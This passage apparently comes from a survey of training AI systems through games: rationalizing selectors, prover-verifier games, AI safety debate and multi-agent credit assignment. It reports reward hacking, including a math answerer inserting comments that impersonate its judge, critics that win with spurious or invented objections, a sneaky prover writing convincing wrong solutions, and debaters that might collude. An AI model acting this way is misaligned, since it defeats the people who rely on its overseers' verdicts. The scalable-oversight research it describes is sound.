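The same thing happens in models that are supposed to explain their predictions. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one component to select a few words from a text and another to predict a rating from those words alone. (They call the first component a generator. "Selector" avoids confusion with GANs.) Both minimise one cost:

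(prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ · (number of words selected) + λ₂ · (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The second term keeps the selection short, and the third favours whole phrases. When the model predicted a beer's appearance rating from a review, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance.

But the training objective doesn't require the selected words to be a reason for the rating. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector that picks the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then get every label right from the position of that word, even if the word is "the".

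Their remedy is a third player, which tries to predict the label from the words left out. The selector earns more when this opponent does worse than the predictor, so it can't leave the real evidence behind. They tested the idea on beer reviews with positive or negative labels, selecting about 10% of the words. In two of the four versions, the selector also received a guess at the label, which makes a private code easier:

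| Version | Prediction accuracy | Selected words that match human annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| With the opponent | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Selector also sees a guess at the label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| The same, with the opponent | 86.2% | 85.7% |

A predictor that read the full text reached 87.6%. The third row has the best accuracy of the four and by far the worst explanations, so choosing by accuracy alone would have meant picking the version that cheats. On a harder dataset, a model that read only the words that version left out was still right 85.8% of the time. The opponent lowered this to 73.6%, which suggests that much of the evidence still lay outside the selection.

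A code may arise even when the selector gains nothing from it. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector only to pick about a tenth of each text, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts got only 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that selection itself had linked meaningless patterns to the labels. Some of the effect may be memorisation, though, since the accuracy did not carry over to new texts. The paper's solution is to add an attacker that looks for words that push the predictor to a wrong label, and to train the predictor to treat those words as uninformative.

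### Letting the verifier ask questions

A prover that sends a single message can establish only claims that have a short written proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the prover and verifier exchange several messages, which in theory allows a weak verifier to check a much wider class of problems. In one test, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs, meaning sets of points joined by lines, were the same apart from the labels on the points. It could pick a point in one graph and ask for its counterpart in the other. Verifiers that could ask such questions learned to do the task well, while the single-message game brought no improvement.

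They also found that minimising the average loss can favour an unsound verifier. Suppose a prover can always fool one verifier on one program in a thousand, while another verifier is wrong 10% of the time on every program. The first has the lower average error but isn't sound. The second is a valid probabilistic proof system, because repeating the exchange and taking a majority vote can make its errors as rare as desired. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore define the losses by the worst case. The verifier minimises its highest error rate on any "yes" instance plus its highest on any "no" instance, and the prover minimises the first rate minus the second. With these losses, the verifier-first equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems, up to a small tolerance.

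Their language-model experiment was simpler than this theory. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Over eight rounds, both models trained on the conversations that ended in a correct verdict. The verifier's accuracy was about 11% higher than that of a verifier trained alone.

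Part of that lead came from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone rejected most programs at the start, so most of its correct verdicts were rejections, and training on them strengthened this tendency. Hammond and Adam-Day fixed this by replacing the verdict with the true answer in a shrinking share of the training examples. The lone verifier then became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the games changed little, with some improving and others getting worse. But the fix reduced the share of programs that each method always got wrong, which is closer to what the theory requires.

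### Solutions that people can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used the game to make solutions to grade-school math problems easier to follow. A model trained only to get the right answer had become accurate but hard to understand, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged its work less reliably than they had before that training.

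In this version the prover is one model with two roles, set by its prompt. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. Each round trains a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, then trains the prover against it. Keeping the old solutions ensures that the verifier can still detect earlier tricks, much as a pool of old answers does for a discriminator.

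Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions as reliably as those of the original model. Its accuracy was about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax".

The balance between prover and verifier mattered here too. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to it. These limits are rough because Kirchner and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each size.

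A small change in the reward brought back something like a private code. The best version of the reward gave every solution with a below-average verifier score the same penalty, so the prover had to be convincing in both roles before correctness made a difference. A second version penalised solutions that didn't fit the role and rewarded the rest for being convincing, but the verifier did not become consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the math.

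Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover in two. A solver trains only for correctness, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong ones. On math problems, the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for the ordinary game. The ordinary game lost much more accuracy here than in OpenAI's work, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

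### When the verifier stops checking

Rewarding a verifier for correct verdicts can also undermine training. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model both to solve problems and to compare its own solutions. They warn of an "Empty Solution Loop", in which the model writes trivially wrong solutions because they are easy to judge, so the verifier role scores well while the solver role stops contributing. This is the prover–verifier form of dominance, and it arises when one role can earn reward by making the other's work worthless.

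Even an honest verifier may have little incentive to check claims. If 87% of the claims it sees are true, it is right 87% of the time by accepting them all. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that reviewed each other's work and then learned whether their verdicts had been correct. The agents gradually began accepting work without the evidence that the rules required. Training that rewarded verdicts for the evidence behind them, rather than for being correct, cut this mutual approval from 65.0% of rounds to 1.0%. The earlier experiments avoided the problem by using about as many "no" instances as "yes" instances, an easy precaution for any designer.

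A model is also poor at verifying work it has just produced. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a proof-writing model asked to grade its own proof in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. The solution was to keep the separate verifier and reward the proof-writer for assessing its own work accurately.

In some problems, every step depends on human judgment, so a program can't check any of them. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, prove that a single prover can still be enough if the result would stay the same even if a small share of the judgments were wrong. The verifier then spot-checks some of the judgments, and the number of checks it needs depends mainly on that share, not on the total number of judgments. If one wrong judgment anywhere can change the result, no such shortcut exists in general. The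 usual proposal for that case is to add a second prover that is rewarded for finding the first one's mistake.

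## Training debaters before a weaker judge

Debate adds a second prover. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge who may know much less than they do, and each trains to win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can neither answer nor check by themselves. A debater that lies should lose, but in practice debaters can fool the judge, and the one arguing against an answer has often learned to do so faster than the one defending it.

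### The 2018 proposal

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Each debater maximises its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. After training, the system can give its answer without holding a debate.

The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, and that self-play can find such an equilibrium.

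A debate follows a single path through a tree of arguments that may be far too large for the judge to read. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions beaches or temperatures, because a good debater raises only the point most likely to change the verdict.

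A debate about counting primes shows how much work debate can save the judge. There are 172 primes below 1,024. If a debater says 173, it must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the debater splits it again, and after ten splits a single number is left. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

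Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include finding the best move in many board games and computing the result of very long simulations. Without the debate, such a judge can normally check only answers that have short proofs.

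The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This was an easy case in one respect, since a debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't lie about its color.

### Errors that neither debater can find

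Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters have a general strategy, because real debaters, unlike perfect players, can't always find the mistake in an argument. In debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, dishonest debaters could often build an obfuscated argument, one that both sides know to be wrong although neither can locate the error.

For example, a dishonest debater can claim that a 2,048-bit composite number is prime, split the range of possible factors into intervals, and claim that none of them contains a factor. A fast test can show that the number is composite without revealing its factors, so the opponent knows that at least one interval contains a factor. To say which, it would have to factor the number, which is infeasible if the number is the product of two large random primes.

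Barnes and Christiano describe a recipe for such arguments in ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or relying on many plausible false claims.

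The judge can't easily tell a long argument with a hidden flaw from a sound one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 100 steps at random misses the mistake nine times out of ten. An honest opponent who can't find the mistake can say only that there must be one somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a debate only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

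One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation to win, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But the argument must be complete and in a form that people can judge, so debate no longer removes the need to construct it.

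### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short path through the tree but no longer ask the opponent to find the error. They released the first version in June 2025 and corrected a mistake in its main theorem in July 2026. The opponent becomes an estimator, which only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the answer.
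2. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this until human judgment can settle the chosen subclaim.

In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the one implied by its new estimates for the parts. In the last round, human judgment replaces the implied probability. The prover gains in proportion to the difference if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one. The estimator receives the opposite reward.

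Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it averages zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages zero. The obfuscated argument therefore earns the prover nothing on average, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

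An honest prover needs two conditions to win, provability and stability. Provability means the prover has a strategy that answers the question and every subclaim correctly. Stability limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. By contrast, a proof with 100 steps has ρ = 100, because a single error invalidates it. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could have no chance of being right.

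Without stability, the estimator could defeat a correct argument by lowering many probabilities slightly. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are right or wrong, so instability makes it less useful but doesn't let a dishonest prover win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold for nearly every question, the prover answers nearly every question correctly in any Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. They recommend several estimator updates for each prover update, since the estimator is the follower.

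The guarantee comes with a weak training signal. For an argument d levels deep, the honest prover's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while the reward for the last round alone can be as high as 1. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed average is 1/4,096. The bound on the estimator's computation grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. In theory, an estimator can therefore keep up with its prover only if each claim splits into very few parts.

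### A test with small language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, describes the first attempt to train language models on this game. The prover had to support an answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage. Both players started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims. The estimator trained at every iteration to match its probabilities to those judgments, and the prover trained by reinforcement learning at every fifth iteration.

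| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | Its errors fluctuated widely, and its accuracy stayed near 60% |
| Subclaims form a stable argument | They drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each player adapts to the other | The prover hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero |
| The final judgments are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

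Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou conclude that even when rewards favour honesty at equilibrium, gradient training may have no practical way to reach that equilibrium.

That warning is reasonable, but Guan and Hou also argue that the rewards and the training method are fundamentally mismatched, which the experiment doesn't establish. The prover barely changed, so the experiment didn't test what the game would train it to do. They also kept the debates shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, and they say the result doesn't refute the theory. It shows that the players need to be able to write coherent subclaims and judge them before they can learn anything from the game.

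### Google DeepMind's experiment

Earlier work on training debaters mostly tested whether debate helped a judge choose between two given answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so it argued for the wrong one half the time. The debaters trained on pairs of better and worse speeches using direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. This setup can make debaters more informative, but it doesn't train any model to give better answers.

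*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that trained the model that produces the answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdict provides the reward. An answerer solves a competition math problem, a critic argues against the solution, and a judge decides whether the final answer is correct.

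One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both the answerer and the critic, with the same weights and different prompts. Each role can reason at length in private before writing what the others see. The judge is a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It reads each debate eight times, and its average verdict sets the rewards. If six of the eight verdicts favour the answerer, the answerer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

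About half of each batch trains the answerer, and the rest trains the critic. For each problem, the program picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed and generates several versions of that turn. It then continues the debate from each version until the judge gives a verdict, so the model learns which solution or critique did better in the same situation.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might pass an older one that supervises it. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the judge read the solution without a critique, and with a run that used the true answers as the reward:

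| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% | Held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between judging alone and training on true answers. The figure is imprecise because it combines three runs without a critic, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and only one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

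Accuracy after the peak matters more than the extra two points, because someone training on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy peaks. A method that stays accurate is therefore safer than one whose training has to stop at the right moment.

### How the judge's errors reveal reward hacking

To tell better solutions from a fooled judge, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Then

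MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

This is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose an answerer solves 70 of 100 problems, and consider three judges, each giving one verdict per problem:

| State of the game | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answerer's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge checks fairly well | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
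| The answerer fools the judge | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| The critic fools the judge | 10 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The answerer is equally good in all three rows, so the reward alone doesn't measure its ability. The MCC falls whichever player fools the judge. It also reflects how much the answerer can still learn, since training works only if right answers earn more reward than wrong ones. In the first row, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. In the second, it accepts 99% and 90%.

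Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. The answerer had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge choose between two solutions, but the answerer hacked that reward even faster.

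With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and these tricks did not appear, though the answerer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often correctly pointed out steps the solution had skipped. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these objections rarely won a majority of the votes.

The critic's prompt told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it almost never conceded that a solution was correct, because its reward depended only on the answerer losing. A critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Training can also override a prompt in useful ways. When Kenton and colleagues told the answerer to give wrong answers, its accuracy still recovered during training to about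 the usual peak.

Since the win rate alone can't measure progress, Kenton and colleagues also played answerers against slightly older and newer critics. The answerer kept improving for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies, as the networks in a GAN can.

### When the critic wins every debate

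These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques became much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. In a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the answerer's accuracy collapsed. An answerer that always loses has nothing to learn from, just like a solver that always fails.

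The critic has an advantage because it writes its objection after seeing the solution, while the answerer must write one that survives any objection. The critic can also win without finding a mistake, by convincing the judge that there must be one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found critiques full of bold type and capital letters that declared the solution catastrophically flawed.

Kenton and colleagues made two changes to restore the balance:

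| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Limit critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grows with the excess | The critic may lack room to explain a subtle error |
| Lower the learning rate by a factor of four | Training takes more steps to reach its peak |

Training behaved similarly at all three word limits, except that at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. Accuracy remained stable. The limit applies only to what the judge reads, so the critic can still reason at length in private. Progress is slower because only half the batch trains the answerer. Sharing weights between the answerer and the critic may make the two roles interfere, but separate weights would double the memory needed.

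Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding the critic for honesty, using the true answers and keeping the answerer frozen. When the critic only had to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this well. When its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. So the critic could recognise errors but had trouble persuading this judge of them, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

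A rebuttal by the answerer can help a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the answerer had misread the problem. Adding a rebuttal raised the answerer's accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge, but a rebuttal made no difference when the stronger judge was used.

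The critic doesn't have to be honest for the scheme to work, because only the answerer's first solution is kept for use. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, provided sound solutions still do better than unsound ones. This standard is sensible, but it means nobody should treat the trained critic's objections as evidence about a solution.

### A similar experiment in which the critic hacked the judge

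Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on math problems before a weaker judge. The answerer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, including the last one, it learned to approve the solution in its first turn and attack it in its second, when the answerer could no longer reply.

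Accuracy can rise under these conditions because training compares solutions to the same problem. In the third row of the example above, the judge accepts only 14% of right answers, but that is twice the rate for wrong ones, so the answerer still gains by being right. This advantage disappears if the critic's tricks work equally well against every solution.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues trained a model that could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Google DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all of the model's weights.

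Those differences may explain why debate helped more at Google DeepMind. They don't explain the hacking so well, because the DeepMind critic behaved in much the same way until it was given a word limit. Letting the critic speak last probably made the problem worse for Wells and colleagues, since the answerer speaks last in DeepMind's three-turn version. No experiment has varied task difficulty, word limits and speaking order separately, so the cause is uncertain.

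### When a critic improves the verdict

A designer can check whether a critic is likely to help before paying for any training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of untrained debaters and judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the answerer argues for its solution and nobody argues against it. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict:

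| Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

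In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. Those two judges also checked less when a critic was present, and tended to summarise its objection instead of testing it. This resembles the prover–verifier failure in which a verifier stops checking, but here the extra argument seems to have caused it.

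The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, which matters because accepting a wrong solution during training rewards a mistake. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The condition on the critic is a well-supported guess, since it rests on only five pairs. The gain for the first pair also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Still, the test is easy to run because it needs only a sample of solutions whose correctness is known.

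It is less clear whether the critic has to keep training. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 with best-of-N selection, which imitates the effect of training without changing any weights. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge scored every solution-critique pair. The group could then calculate what happens if the answerer submits the best of several solutions and the critic replies with the best of several critiques.

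On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, but choosing stronger critiques brought no measurable gain over using ordinary ones. Rebuttals helped with programming and logic puzzles but hurt with formal math proofs.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. Both findings could be correct. Best-of-N selection treats each question separately, so the answerer can't discover a trick on one question and reuse it on the next, as it can over a long training run. A fixed critic may be adequate until the answerer learns what the critic tends to miss, as happened with frozen critics and discriminators for language models. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main tests, too few to rule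 out a small benefit from stronger critiques.

### Questions without checkable answers

Researchers can measure whether debate works on math problems because the answers are known, but people hope to use debate where no answer key exists, for instance to judge a research plan or a summary of a long document. In math, even a weak judge can often redo a calculation, but Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it harder on these other tasks to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one.

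The experiment also left out much of what debate offers in theory. Its judge had to rule on the final answer alone, and a wrong step doesn't prove that answer wrong, so a judge that accepts the critic's objection may still have to solve the problem itself. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, the debaters narrow the dispute to one small point that the judge can check.

Without true answers, a designer also loses the measurements that made these experiments informative. The MCC can't be calculated, and a falling win rate for the answerer could mean that the critic has become better at finding real errors or just more forceful. The critic's win rate also can't guide the choice of a word limit, because it doesn't show which objections were too long to include. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models and using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of the true answers. That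 would expose tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not errors that both judges share.

Debate also requires the opponents to compete. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two systems that already share a harmful aim could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and rewarding each for exposing the other. Training on math can't show whether this approach would work for models with something to gain from cooperating.

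Prover–estimator debate may suit some questions without an answer key better than it suits mathematics. A few errors would usually invalidate a proof, but not necessarily a conclusion that rests on many independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and debating the rest.

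## Training teammates on a shared reward

Teammates all receive the same reward, unlike debaters, who compete for a judge's verdict. No teammate gains from another's failure, but the reward doesn't show who earned it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each player and each move contributed to the result. Without a good solution, training can produce lazy agents that contribute little.

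### How a lazy agent arises

Suppose agents A and B can each work or rest. A's work adds 6 to the team's reward and B's adds 2. During training, each works half the time at random, so the average reward is 4. Under a shared reward, an agent's action becomes more likely when the team scores above average and less likely when it scores below.

| A | B | Team's reward | Shared signal to B | Counterfactual signal to B |
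|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 8 | +4 | +1 |
| Works | Rests | 6 | +2 | −1 |
| Rests | Works | 2 | −2 | +1 |
| Rests | Rests | 0 | −4 | −1 |

B receives +2 for resting while A works, and −2 for working while A rests. Working is still better for B on average (+1, compared with −1 for resting), but A's choice changes B's signal by 6, while B's own choice changes it by only 2. B therefore needs many attempts to learn that its work helps, and each extra teammate adds noise.

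More attempts don't always help. Suppose instead that either agent can finish the task alone and earn the team a reward of 8. Once A succeeds every time, the reward is 8 whatever B does, so B gets no learning signal. Also, if B is clumsy at first and gets in A's way, the shared reward trains B to do nothing, and B misses the practice that would make it useful.

In the language-model teams that *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys, training has to divide credit over many steps as well as among agents.

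### Value decomposition and counterfactual baselines

Researchers developed two standard remedies in 2018, before anyone trained teams of language models. Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced one of them, value decomposition. Each agent has its own function that predicts the value of its actions, and training fits the sum of these predictions to the team's reward. In the first example, the fitted functions rate working 6 higher than resting for A and 2 higher for B. Each agent then picks the action its own function rates highest, so A's choices no longer obscure the value of B's.

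The sum is accurate only if the agents' contributions add up, and they don't when either agent can finish the task alone. In that case, the best additive fit assigns a value of 4 to each agent's work. It predicts a reward of 10 when both work and 2 when neither does, but the true rewards are 8 and 0.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed counterfactual baselines. An agent's baseline is the average reward the team would get if its teammates acted the same and it sampled its action again from its policy. In the first example, when A works and B rests, the team gets 6. B's usual mix of working and resting would have earned an average of 7, so B's signal is 6 − 7 = −1. The last column of the table shows that B now gets +1 for working and −1 for resting, whatever A does. The drawback is that the team never observed what the other actions would have earned, so a separate network has to estimate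 it.

A language-model agent could send too many different messages to average the team's result over all of them, so some methods remove the agent instead. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits an agent with the difference between the team's results with and without that agent. This often helped a two-agent team on math problems, though the gains varied between models and datasets.

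Measuring an agent's credit by removing it from the team gives the wrong answer when agents can replace each other. If two agents can each earn the full reward of 8 alone, removing one leaves the reward unchanged, so neither gets any credit. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Each agent adds 8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 4. An exact calculation for ten agents needs the reward of all 1,024 possible subteams, which usually takes too much computation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) supplements the shared reward with a Shapley-based reward for each agent.

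### A planner that does the reasoner's work

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which one language model plays two roles with different prompts. The planner breaks down a math problem and gives instructions, which the reasoner carries out. They take turns until the planner declares the problem finished and the reasoner states the answer. The only reward is for a correct final answer. ReMA trains with a multi-turn form of GRPO that gives every turn in an exchange the same credit.

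After training, the reasoner often copied the planner, summarised it or returned nothing. This happened even though taking turns might be expected to discourage laziness, since a blank message leaves the next agent with less to work from. In one exchange, the problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed the two Ls but missed the two Es, so it arrived at 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoner returned a blank, the planner ended the exchange, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer.

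Zhang and colleagues measured laziness using the model's attention, the mechanism through which each new token draws on earlier ones. They blocked all attention to one message and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next message changed, using KL divergence. A copied message has little influence by this measure, because the original is still visible. But an influential message isn't necessarily useful, since a confident mistake that misleads the planner would also score highly.

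Before training, both roles had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, went from 75.0 to 74.4. With prompts that told the reasoner never to give trivial replies, the score was 75.6, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training. Chance could easily explain these score differences of three and six problems, so the change in influence is much better evidence of laziness than the scores are.

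### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns to stop long exchanges from dominating. Suppose two exchanges start the same way and earn the same above-average reward, but one takes two turns and the other six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second, so training reinforces the choice that led to the shorter exchange three times as strongly. They prove that the shorter exchange has the larger gradient unless the longer one's gradient was at least three times as large before the division.

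In the first 20 training steps, exchanges with blank or copied messages were consistently shorter than the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the division favours these shorter exchanges.

This explanation is incomplete. The paper also claims that when two exchanges both score below average, the shorter one receives a smaller penalty, but the paper's inequality implies a larger penalty. The division therefore strengthens the penalty for a lazy failure as much as the reward for a lazy success. If lazy exchanges succeed as often as the others, the two effects cancel on average. The division gives laziness a lasting advantage only when lazy exchanges do better than average, for instance because the reasoner's early attempts confuse a capable planner.

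### Repairing ReMA

The repaired system, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

1. It drops the division by T.
2. It gives each message extra credit for its influence on the next one. A single exchange gives a noisy estimate, so the program averages the influence of messages with nearly the same meaning across many attempts.
3. It lets the reasoner discard its earlier messages and start again. After a restart, the program hides those messages and recalculates the probability of the final answer. The restart earns +1 if hiding them makes a right answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the opposite.

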